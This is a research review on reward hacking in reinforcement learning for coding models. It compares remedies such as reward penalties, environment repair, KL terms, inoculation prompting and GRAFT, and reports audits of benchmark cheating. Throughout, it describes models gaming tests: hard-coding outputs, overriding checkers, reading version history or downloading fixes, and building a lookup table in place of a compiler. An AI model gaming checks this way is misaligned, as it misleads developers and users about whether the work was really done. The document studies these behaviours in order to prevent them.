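Advantage Modification uses a "shortcut" direction that can be found without a large collection of hacks. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, the revised version of *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) find it from 60 pairs of sentences about topics other than programming. In one pair, one speaker plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closed tickets, and the other plans to fix the underlying problem. The two sentences are otherwise as similar as possible.

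For each sentence, Wu and Tang take the activations at its last token, from layers between 60 and 75% of the way through the model. The direction d is the average of h⁺ − h⁻ over all 60 pairs, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two sentences in a pair. A response with activations h scores h·d. The direction correctly ordered all 20 held-out pairs. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated passed the same test, but they followed the rise in hacking less closely during training.

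The direction also hardly changed in models trained with or without the loophole. That check didn't include models trained with the penalty, which creates pressure to change the direction.

According to the paper, the score for a rollout comes from the last token of the prompt. Taken literally, this would give every response to the same problem the same score and make the penalty zero, so the score presumably comes from the response. The method compares each score with the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a relative score z. Responses with a below-average score pay nothing. For the others, the two versions of the penalty change the reward r as follows:

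additive: r − αz

multiplicative: r × (1 − α × s(z))

Here s(z) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z grows, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Despite the method's name, the penalty acts on the reward, and GRPO then computes the advantage from the reduced reward. In this order, normalisation can undo a mild discount, as happens when a caught hack still earns more than the failures in its group. Wu and Tang argue the opposite, that this order protects the discount from normalisation. A discount applied to the finished advantage could not be undone this way, but the advantages would no longer sum to zero, so failures would not gain what the hacks lose.

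The strength and form of the penalty matter even if a detector separates hacks from failures perfectly. In a hypothetical group of 16 that contains only hacks and failures, a hack earns 3.5 before the penalty and a failure earns 0.5, so training discourages the hack only if the penalty lowers its reward below 0.5.

| Hacks in the group | Additive, α = 2 | Additive, α = 5 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
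|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | −4.89 | 0.55 | −2.40 |
| 8 | 1.56 | −1.34 | 0.96 | −1.57 |
| 12 | 2.38 | 0.70 | 1.27 | −0.95 |

As hacks become common, each one looks more typical of its group, so its relative score falls. The additive penalty with α = 2 therefore stops working once hacks dominate the group. The multiplicative version with α = 2 always brings a flagged hack to zero or below, because s(z) is never less than 0.5.

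### Accuracy with and without the loophole

Wu and Tang set α to 2 in their main runs. They also tried removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes its training responses, without changing the reward. All columns in the table except the last are for models trained with the loophole. Hack rates again come from tests with the loophole open, and accuracy (pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt) comes from tests with it closed.

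| Model and remedy | Hack rate | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode, trained without loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, none | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, direction removed | 72.3% | 6.1% | 60.9% | 49.0% | 12.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 58.9% | 48.6% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% | 51.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% | 6.8% |
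| Llama-3.2-3B, direction removed | 53.4% | 3.0% | 44.5% | 40.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, additive | 47.8% | 3.0% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiplicative | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% | 41.8% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty recovered about three-quarters of the LeetCode accuracy that Phi-4-mini lost to the loophole, and about two-thirds of what Llama-3.2-3B lost. The models still solved a fifth to a quarter fewer LeetCode problems than the no-loophole baseline. The same penalty barely reduced accuracy in training without the loophole, so the remaining gap probably comes from hacking that the penalty failed to prevent rather than from interference with honest solutions.

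That result is surprising because the penalty also affects honest solutions. Some responses in a group nearly always score above average, even if none is a hack. If one of these responses is correct, the multiplicative formula with α = 2 gives it a reward of zero or less, which is below the 0.5 that an unflagged failure earns. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to correctness, correct solutions would still earn an average reward of about 1.1, and failures about 0.2. Learning could therefore continue, but with a much noisier signal.

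In training without the loophole, Phi-4-mini's LeetCode score was about a sixth lower with each of the other two remedies than with no remedy, but this gap could be due to chance. Llama-3.2-3B, also trained without the loophole, scored higher on MBPP with the multiplicative penalty (48.8%) than without a remedy (42.2%).

### At what strength does each effect appear?

In both systems, hacking falls sharply when the penalty strength rises from 1 to 2. For Phi-4-mini with the multiplicative penalty, the hack rate drops from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2, then levels off. The two scales aren't interchangeable, since λ multiplies a score between 0 and 1 while α multiplies a relative score or scales a discount. In both systems, though, the threshold is the point where a hack earns less reward than an ordinary failure. HACKTRACE should reach it for caught shortcuts at a λ of about 1.2, and the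 multiplicative penalty reaches it for every flagged hack once α exceeds about 1.7.

The penalty strength at which correct solutions start to decline depends more on how the penalty treats honest responses. With HACKTRACE, honest passes during the first 120 steps were 28.7% at both λ = 2 and λ = 10, so neither strength clearly reduced them. With the first self-report probe, honest passes in steps 260 to 360 were 16.8% at λ = 2 but only about 6% at λ = 10. Accuracy under the additive version of Advantage Modification peaks at α = 2 and is lower at α = 5, where an above-average score can remove a correct solution's entire reward.

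These sweeps tested only widely spaced strengths. Wu and Tang also chose α = 2 from a sweep on Phi-4-mini, so that model's main result may look somewhat better than a fresh run would. Llama-3.2-3B is a fairer test of α = 2, and its hack rate also fell substantially.

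## Can hacking be suppressed without penalising responses?

Penalties leave the loophole open. Instead of penalising responses, developers can close the loophole, limit how far training moves the model, change the training prompt, or confine what the model learns from hacks to parameters that they later delete. These methods don't lower the reward of flagged responses, but some still interfere with learning to program.

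### Repairing the tests during training

Online environment repair, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, lets a hack keep its reward but closes the loophole behind it. It adds these steps to GRPO:

1. A detector examines every rollout that passes the visible tests. It ignores the model's explanations and looks for signs that the program changed protected test files, read stored answers, redefined equality or ended the test run early. It also reruns the program in a clean copy of the project.
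2. When the detector flags a rollout, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, receives the project, the program and the evidence. It proposes a patch, for example one that makes the tests read-only or moves stored answers out of reach.
3. An automatic check accepts the patch only if it leaves the problem statement and existing tests intact, makes the flagged program fail, and still lets a reference solution and earlier honest solutions pass. The repair model gets three tries.
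4. The repaired project replaces the old one from the next training step. In one version, the training code also copies the repair to similar projects.

The check in step 3 makes false alarms nearly harmless. To pass it, a patch must reject the flagged program and accept the reference solution. If the flagged program is correct, no patch can do both, provided the tests give every correct program the same result. False alarms set off 448 repair jobs in the two main runs, and the check rejected every resulting patch.

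Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest and 3,000 hacking examples, then ran GRPO for 160 steps on 256 repositories with eight kinds of loophole. Before these runs, they committed to measuring mainly the mean hack rate during training and the true pass rate afterwards on 120 other tasks whose loopholes stayed open. Without repair, the mean hack rate was 36.9% and the true pass rate was 9.48%. The rates were 0.30% and 18.96% with repairs to individual projects, and 0.06% and 19.69% with copied repairs.

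Both measures met the criteria set in advance, but the criterion for correctness was lenient. It allowed the repaired run to score up to 2 points below the unmitigated run, which had barely improved on the 9.1% scored before training.

| Remedy | Mean hack rate in training | Hack rate, test tasks | True pass rate, test tasks | Pass@8, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 9.5% | 21.7% |
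| Repair during training, individual | 0.30% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, copied | 0.06% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| Repair before training, individual | 37.2% | 84.7% | 10.3% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, copied | 0.05% | 0.3% | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| Penalty, same detector | 0.14% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 38.3% |
| Screening, same detector | 0.23% | 0.1% | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| KL term, β = 0.05 | 30.5% | 79.4% | 8.4% | 22.5% |

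Repair automatically lowers the hack rate in training, because a program counts as a hack only if it passes. The test tasks give better evidence of a change in behaviour, since their loopholes were left open. The individual repairs covered only 81 of the 256 training repositories, yet hacking almost vanished across the whole set. Closing the loophole early on some tasks apparently kept hacking from spreading to the others.

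Repair doesn't remove hacking that a model has already learned. Lu and colleagues also began repairs with a model that was hacking in 88.3% of its training responses. The rate in training fell to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts at the test tasks and solved only 10.3%.

Repairing projects before training can work almost as well as repairing them during training. When the repair model handled each project separately, it fixed only 9 of the 256, and hacking spread as usual. Copying repairs to similar projects raised the number fixed to 192, which kept hacking near zero even though the other 64 were still open to hacking.

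Repair's advantage over penalties and screening is less certain. The penalty did worst of the three, partly because correct but slow programs exceeded the short time limit on the detector's clean rerun, and it removed the reward from more than ten times as many correct solutions as hacks. Screening came within 2 points of the best repair run in the table. That gap could be due to chance, because Lu and colleagues trained only one model per method, and the versions of repair during training that kept hacking near zero scored from 17.5 to 20.9% on the test tasks. They also didn't train a no-loophole baseline.

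The repair method cannot fix hacks that the detector misses. In 32 further repositories, the tests were already sealed off but covered only two or three examples each. In one problem, both examples (3 and 7) had the answer 1, and the model learned to return 1 for every number of the form 2ᵏ − 1, which is wrong for 15. Such a program touches no protected file, so the detector misses it. Hacking averaged 22.2% with the standard repair method and 22.3% without it.

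Lu and colleagues then ran the passing solutions to each problem on five new inputs. If the outputs disagreed, the repair model wrote more tests. Hacking fell to 2.1%. The true pass rate on the test tasks was 13.9%, compared with 13.0% without repair, so removing these hacks brought no visible loss in capability and no clear gain.

Closing loopholes also works on models that have finished training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave tool-using agents multi-step tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Simple changes to the environment reduced the share of runs with an exploit from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a file that held the answers and copied them. When Thaman removed the folder containing the file, o3 solved the task honestly. But Thaman changed only the evaluation and didn't train any models, so the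 result doesn't show how closing loopholes during training affects what a model learns.

### Staying close to the starting model

Because the KL term in GRPO's objective discourages any change in the model's token probabilities, it holds back new hacks and new ways of solving problems alike. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best possible model under this term obeys a simple rule on each problem:

odds of passing after training = odds of passing before training × e^(1/β)

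The odds are the share of responses that pass divided by the share that fail. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its responses and hacks it in 0.1%. With β = 0.3, the best possible model solves it about 75% of the time and hacks it 0.75% of the time. With β = 1, the figures are 23% and 0.23%. The stronger KL term cuts both hacks and correct solutions by more than two-thirds.

A weak KL term may only delay hacking. With β = 0.05, the odds of passing grow by a factor of e²⁰, or almost 500 million. On a problem that the model can't solve, a hack that starts in one in a thousand responses would end up in nearly all of them if training continued long enough.

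In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication task, adding a KL term with β = 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem. The KL term also kept wrong answers at about 13% of accepted answers, their share before training, because it preserved the starting model's mixture of right and wrong answers. It would help only if training without it would increase the share of wrong answers.

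In code, the same nominal KL weight, β = 0.05, has given very different results. In the repository experiment, hacking began to rise sharply at step 83 instead of step 72, then became almost as common as it was without the KL term. In a LeetCode experiment with the run_tests() loophole, the KL term eliminated hacking, but accuracy hardly rose above its level before training. One possible reason is that the model in the repository experiment had already learned from 3,000 hacking examples, so keeping it close to its starting point gave less protection. The experiments also differ in their rewards and tasks.

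### Regularising only the default behaviour

That LeetCode experiment comes from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a narrower use of the KL term. The researchers observe that behaviour learned under one system prompt (a general instruction that precedes the user's request) often appears under others. They attribute this to a default character, or persona, that influences the model's responses under every prompt. If training changes this persona, the new behaviour spreads widely.

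Their method, persona-preserving regularisation, rewards the model as usual under one system prompt, here one for a programmer. The model also writes responses without any system prompt, and a KL term holds only these close to what the starting model would write:

loss = GRPO loss with the programmer prompt + 0.05 × KL with no system prompt

The model can therefore change under the programmer prompt, limited only by the parameters that both prompts share. The KL term needs no detector and is largest for responses that the starting model would rarely give by default, such as a newly discovered hack.

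| Method | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Hack rate, programmer prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt | Hack rate, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, unmitigated | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL term | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

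Hacking fell from 49.8% to 0.2% under the programmer prompt, and accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than with unmitigated GRPO. Across all four prompts that Zhao and colleagues tested, accuracy averaged 44.2% with the new method, 44.0% with unmitigated GRPO and 40.3% with the ordinary KL term. The starting model averaged 39.5%.

These gains are small compared with the variation between results. Under the programmer prompt, accuracy has a spread of 6.3 points for unmitigated GRPO and 3.8 points for the new method. Without a system prompt, unmitigated GRPO didn't improve on the starting model. The experiment also lacks a no-loophole baseline.

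Surprisingly, the hack disappeared even under the programmer prompt, where no KL term applied. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on hacking examples with a similar term. The model still hacked in 74.2% of its responses under the training prompt but in only 10.7% under other prompts, so the term mostly confined the hack to one prompt instead of preventing it. They suggest that reinforcement learning behaves differently because the model must produce a hack before the reward can reinforce it, and the KL term makes that rarer under every prompt. They haven't tested this explanation, and a model that already hacks often might well keep doing so under its training prompt.

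### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompt saying that the model may, or even should, game the tests. They remove this instruction before using the model. They hope the model will learn to hack when asked, and that its behaviour without the instruction will change much less.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that hard-coded the expected output. When the training prompt told the model to care only about passing the provided tests, the model later produced more correct solutions and fewer hacks than after the same training without that instruction. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well, so the effect depended on what the instruction said.

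In reinforcement learning, an instruction to hack also reduces the number of honest attempts from which the model can learn. Khalifa and colleagues told two models exactly how to override the checking function in Countdown-Code. Both models hacked in nearly 100% of their training responses, but almost never hacked after the instruction was removed. These hack rates don't show whether the models learned to solve the puzzles from so few honest attempts.

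The method was much less reliable in Wong and colleagues' December 2025 LeetCode runs, where some models rarely hacked after training and others hacked in almost all their responses. The prompt that prevented the most hacking told the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also reduced performance the most. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem. Without a system prompt, their inoculated models hacked in 23.3% of responses on average, with a spread of 17.4 points, and were less accurate than before training.

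Part of the loss in capability probably comes from the model getting less practice at honest solutions. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested inoculation prompting on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code. When every training puzzle could be hacked, inoculation prompting reduced but did not eliminate hacking, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with their own method. When half the puzzles had a read-only test and the prompt said so, the two methods did equally well on both measures. The model could then keep learning to solve the protected puzzles even if it hacked all the others.

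Recontextualization might avoid the loss of practice. As Ward and colleagues describe it, the model writes its responses under the ordinary prompt, and the training code adds the permission to hack only when it computes the update. The permission therefore doesn't encourage hacks while the model is writing. However, the update trains the model on responses it wrote under a different prompt, which could make learning less stable. Ward and colleagues don't include recontextualization in their comparison, so it's unclear whether it preserves more correct solutions in these coding environments.

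### Storing the hack in removable parameters

Ward and colleagues call their method GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). They freeze the original model and add two equally large sets of new neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to discard. Both sets are active while the model writes its training responses. Unflagged responses update both sets, but flagged responses update only the discardable set, which the developer deletes after training.

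The detector decides which neurons learn from a response and leaves its reward unchanged. To keep the detector from acting as a hidden penalty, Ward and colleagues double the update to the discardable neurons for flagged responses, which makes up for the other neurons not being updated. They also calculate each group's mean reward from only the unflagged responses. In the group with four hacks at 3.5 points and 12 failures at 0.5, this gives each failure an advantage of zero instead of −0.56. Each hack gets an advantage of +2.24, but only the discardable neurons learn from it.

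In the main experiment, the detector recognised one kind of Countdown-Code hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. It missed other kinds, such as deleting the rule that each number must appear exactly once. Ward and colleagues started from a Qwen3-8B model that they had fine-tuned on data containing a few hacks, so it already hacked in 4.7% of its responses. When they penalised flagged responses, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of its responses, so a developer who relied on the detector would have seen no hacking.

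With GRAFT, up to 38% of responses contained the detectable hack before Ward and colleagues deleted the extra neurons. Afterwards, 1.6% of responses were hacks of any kind. The model solved 79.2% of the puzzles in a version without the loophole, compared with 60.2% before reinforcement learning, although the paper's main text gives the gain as roughly 16 points. These are averages over eight seeds. When the method updated both sets of neurons on every response, the model solved about as many puzzles but still hacked in roughly 22% of its responses, so the separation caused the difference in hacking.

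GRAFT also trains the permanent neurons on their own in a second environment that has no loophole, in this case a set of LeetCode problems. This wasn't necessary in Countdown-Code, where models trained without it solved 77.8% of the puzzles and hacked in 0.4% of their responses. But in two of six toy environments, performance fell to almost zero without it.

The undetectable hacks probably stayed rare because the detectable one already earned the full reward, so the model had little to gain from finding another. But if nearly every response contains the detectable hack, the permanent neurons have few honest solutions to learn from. In one toy sorting task, this stopped the model from learning to sort, and a penalty did slightly better. Honest responses also update both sets of neurons, so deleting one set may remove useful skills. Ward and colleagues report that GRAFT often performed worse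 on the intended task than penalties did. Their reinforcement learning experiments used only simple rule-based detectors, so a language-model judge with less predictable errors might give different results.

### What a developer must know beforehand

| Remedy | Knowledge of the loophole | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Repair before training | Enough to find it in advance | A way to confirm that correct solutions still pass |
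| Repair during training | Which kinds of program behaviour are suspicious | A repair model, and reference or known honest solutions |
| Ordinary KL term | None | A starting model that rarely hacks |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | None | A starting model that rarely hacks by default, and a separate training prompt |
| Inoculation prompting and recontextualization | Enough to ask for hacking, and preferably to describe the hack | A model that hacks much less without the request |
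| GRAFT | How to detect at least one common form | Extra parameters, and often an environment without the loophole |

The two KL methods need the least information because they treat any unfamiliar behaviour as suspect, so they offer little protection against a hack the model learned before reinforcement learning, for instance from fine-tuning data. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, worked best in LeetCode when the prompt described the loophole, but a developer who can describe a loophole that precisely can usually close it.

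Repair during training requires only a general idea of how programs cheat. Lu and colleagues tested this on 64 tasks with two kinds of loophole that were absent from training, such as test answers hidden in an encoded environment variable. The detector recognised all 731 exploits that the models produced on these tasks. Models trained with copied repairs never hacked the tasks and solved 54.1% of them, while the model trained without mitigation hacked in 26.2% of its attempts and solved 42.4%. Models trained with penalties or screening, using the same detector, didn't hack the tasks either, and solved 51.4% and 53.1% respectively. So the choice of detector seems to have mattered more here than whether its flags led to a repair, a penalty or screening.

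## Do the results hold for larger models and other coding tasks?

The arithmetic of a group-based update doesn't depend on the model's size. But scale can change how often the model solves problems without reward hacking, which hacks it can find, and how well a detector recognises them.

Whether the results hold for larger models depends partly on how hard their tasks are. In the LeetCode environment, the accuracy that a detector needs falls from 90% for a model that solves 20% of its problems to 60% for one that solves 80%. Reward hacking should therefore be easier to prevent in a stronger model on the same problems. But developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, and on a task that the model solves 5% of the time, the detector needs to be 97.5% accurate.

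Whole repositories also offer more ways to cheat. An agent may find the reference solution in the project's version history, download it, or read a copy of the hidden tests elsewhere on the disk. A remedy that worked against one known loophole may not work against these.

### Closing loopholes in production training

There is little evidence about remedies used in training large commercial models. Luo and colleagues describe two projects, both of which closed loopholes. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi's developers used a separate "hack agent" to search the training environments for leaks. It tried known exploits and looked for new ones, and the developers tightened access in response. DeepSeek found that its agents looked for answers through unintended routes during production training, and it restricted their access to files, sockets and the network. Luo and colleagues give no hack rates or coding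 scores for either project, so readers can't tell from their account how well the repairs worked or how they affected capability.

The repository-level agent in *The Verification Horizon* both cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but only in comparison with an unmitigated run.

Luo and colleagues' repairs to three benchmark tasks show why closing a loophole is harder in a repository. In one task, they blocked the command that an agent had used to read a protected commit, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts.

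Repairing a task successfully can also reveal that it is too hard. On another task, three models had passed by downloading a published description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. After Luo and colleagues blocked network access, only one of nine new attempts passed, and the judges considered that pass legitimate. In reinforcement learning, all the rollouts on a task this hard would often fail, leaving no training signal.

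### A training experiment with 20 billion parameters

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran controlled experiments on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. They taught it a short set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained the original model and two rule-trained versions for 50 steps on coding tasks that had exploitable tests and allowed tool use over many turns.

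Khursheed and colleagues measured hacking with ImpossibleBench, which changes the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. A correct solution can't pass, so every pass counts as a hack. On the version built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rule-trained models reached 52% and 13%, so knowing the rule didn't prevent hacking. The researchers attribute the difference between those two rates to variation between runs.

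Rewarding rule-following answers during coding training didn't help either. Khursheed and colleagues added single-turn questions to every training step and rewarded answers that followed the rules. The answers made up about a quarter of the text the model produced in training, and some of the questions were about not gaming a metric, but the models hacked just as much on ImpossibleBench. The reward for honest conversation apparently didn't carry over to code, at least in this amount.

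Khursheed and colleagues found that training on exploitable tests raised the models' solve rate on unaltered problems from LiveCodeBench, which are short, but lowered it on those from SWE-bench, which are longer repository tasks. Many of the small-model experiments used only short problems, so they may not detect damage that appears in repository work. They may also overstate how directly hacking replaces skill, since the models in this study got better at short problems while learning to cheat on them.

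Detection rates also depended on the choice of tasks. Khursheed and colleagues gave the hacking transcripts to three Claude models and set each one's threshold to flag 2% of honest passes. On the repository tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. This gap largely disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model hacked. The rule-trained models mostly hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to recognise, and had not become better at hiding a given hack. A catch rate measured on one set of tasks may therefore be wrong for another.

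### Learning to fix bugs without learning to hack

As a control, Khursheed and colleagues trained the two rule-trained models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-smith collection. The training code restored the original tests before scoring each attempt, so a model gained nothing by editing them.

After 50 steps, both models hacked less on the repository version of ImpossibleBench than before. On the short problems, one model's hack rate stayed at 0.5% and the other's rose to 6.4%. One model also hacked more, 30% compared with 23% before, on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly non-programming tasks whose prompts explain how the answer will be graded. For example, a model asked for a thank-you note might be told that the grader counts words like "grateful".

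Reinforcement learning on code therefore doesn't have to produce the large increase in hacking that came with exploitable tests. The smaller increases that did occur with SWE-smith could be due to chance, because Khursheed and colleagues trained each model on it only once. They also don't report solve rates after this training, so it's unclear whether the models became better programmers. The SWE-smith tasks also differ from the exploitable ones, so this control doesn't show what would happen if the models trained on the same tasks without the loopholes.

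### Smaller gaps in stronger models

There is much more evidence about finished models, but it can't isolate the effect of a training remedy because commercial models differ in many other ways. It can show how often capable agents cheat, though two sets of results on this seem to conflict.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents started from a specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests. Each visible test checks a single feature, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure of hacking is a simple difference:

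gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all models passed almost all visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. Zhao and colleagues ranked strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge, which they acknowledge is a coarse measure. Even strong agents had large gaps, such as 43 to 48 points for Claude Code running Opus 4.6, depending on how an outer program selected and refined its attempts.

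Longer programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer programs contain more connections between features, which tests of individual features don't check.

Agents often wrote separate pieces of code that each worked alone but couldn't share information. This flaw was more common than deliberate tricks, which accounted for few of the failures. It caused one database to pass only 35% of the hidden tests, even though it passed every visible one. A detector that looks for tampering wouldn't flag such a program, so a penalty based on that detector wouldn't reduce the program's reward.

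Some exploits were blatant, however. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier candidate in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting on exploitable tests can therefore discard a working program even without any training, as happened here.

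Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap for the database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it for the compiler by 25 points. Better tests help most when the agent can already do the work and lacks only the incentive.

### More cheating in newer releases, then a sharp fall

Luo and colleagues measured violation rates on matched SWE-bench Pro tasks. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

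Their full results also let us compare cheating with apparent coding ability. The table counts every SWE-bench Pro task that each model attempted, so its proportions differ slightly from the matched rates above. "Other undeserved" passes did not fully complete the task but showed no clear evidence of deliberate cheating. The last column subtracts these and the cheating passes from the total.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Passed | With a violation | Other undeserved | Remaining passes |
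|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Fable 5.1 had 32 legitimate passes, up from 13 for Fable 5, although the pass rate alone would make it look like a much weaker programmer. Astra also passed fewer tasks than Sol but had almost three times as many legitimate passes.

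These increases don't measure a gain in skill. Fable 5 might have solved many of the 39 tasks honestly if it hadn't found the answers. Unequal access to the version history or the internet may also have given the newest models fewer chances to cheat. Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task and the others had one, so it had more chances to pass and to commit a violation. Two OpenAI models passed all 104 tasks, which suggests that the sample favoured tasks they could pass. If so, that selection may partly explain Astra's lower score.

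The results are less consistent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Sol passed 82 of 89 tasks and Astra passed 72, but without violations and other undeserved passes, the totals were 71 and 72. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, however, legitimate passes fell from 81 to 70. Neither model had more than two violations, so less cheating can't explain that decline.

The steep rise was also largely specific to SWE-bench Pro. On the other four benchmarks, no model's matched violation rate exceeded 13%. Most of the later fall came from a drop in one kind of cheating, in which models used version history to find the solution. Across all five benchmarks, such cases fell from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models and from 84 to 1 between Sol and Astra.

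### How both trends can be true

SpecBench's gap and Luo and colleagues' violation rate measure different things. Every hidden test that a program fails widens the gap, whether the cause is a trick or a bug. Nearly all models pass almost all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100% minus the hidden-test score, and a model that programs better will have a smaller gap even if it is just as likely to cheat. The violation rate leaves out failed attempts and ordinary bugs.

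The benchmarks also differ in the opportunities they give an agent to cheat. A SpecBench agent builds a program from skeleton code, so there is no project history containing the finished solution. A SWE-bench Pro agent works in an existing project, and in some runs it could find the fix with a few commands. Skill at searching a repository helps an agent both to repair the project and to find the existing answer. The same improvement could therefore shrink the gap in SpecBench and raise the violation rate in SWE-bench Pro.

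There is also little overlap between the models. The Anthropic and OpenAI models in SpecBench were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, whereas Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest violation rates. SpecBench might have shown more deliberate exploits with those two models. Testing the same models in both settings, with the same access to files and the internet, would show how much of the conflict remains.

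### Looking for answers that aren't there

Violation rates depend on whether cheating succeeds, so in *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) counted attempts to cheat in an environment designed to contain no answers. Nine models each tried 20 tasks three times, working on the code of Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed future commits from the version history, blocked the network and made the environment read-only, so the models could inspect the code and propose a fix but not edit anything.

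Eight of the nine models tried to recover the existing fix. Some looked for later commits or tried to download the current source. Others examined git's internal storage for deleted objects or searched the whole disk for another copy of the project. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository and rewind it, so the fix might still be there. It searched the version history, the network and the disk before returning to the task.

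The models differed widely. On the second half of the task list, both MiniMax models made flagged attempts on nine of ten tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code was flagged once on those tasks, for searching installed packages during a build problem, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8's only flag across all 20 tasks was for the same kind of search.

Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome earlier cheating problems, but an audit cited by Luo and colleagues contradicts this. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited 731 runs with Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and found that the model looked up the published solution in 57% of runs and searched the version history in 9%. The two studies used different prompts, tools and tasks, so good behaviour in a locked environment doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in an open one.

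Attempts were most common on the hardest tasks, as expected from the reward calculations for small models. No model made a flagged attempt when asked to correct a malformed email address or add a file type. The connection with difficulty is only approximate, however, because Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varied, and the reward would also vary little on a task that every model fails.

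Gui argues that the models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, because when Lu and colleagues closed the training loopholes after small models had learned to hack, those models still hacked wherever other loopholes remained open. But Gui didn't train any models, and some of the flagged commands could come from a habit of looking for a newer version of the source, which an engineer without internet restrictions might also do.

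The study gives no solve rates, so it can't show whether these searches led the models to solve fewer tasks. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed, tried to download it and checked for later versions of the project. When every attempt failed, it worked out a fix from the code.
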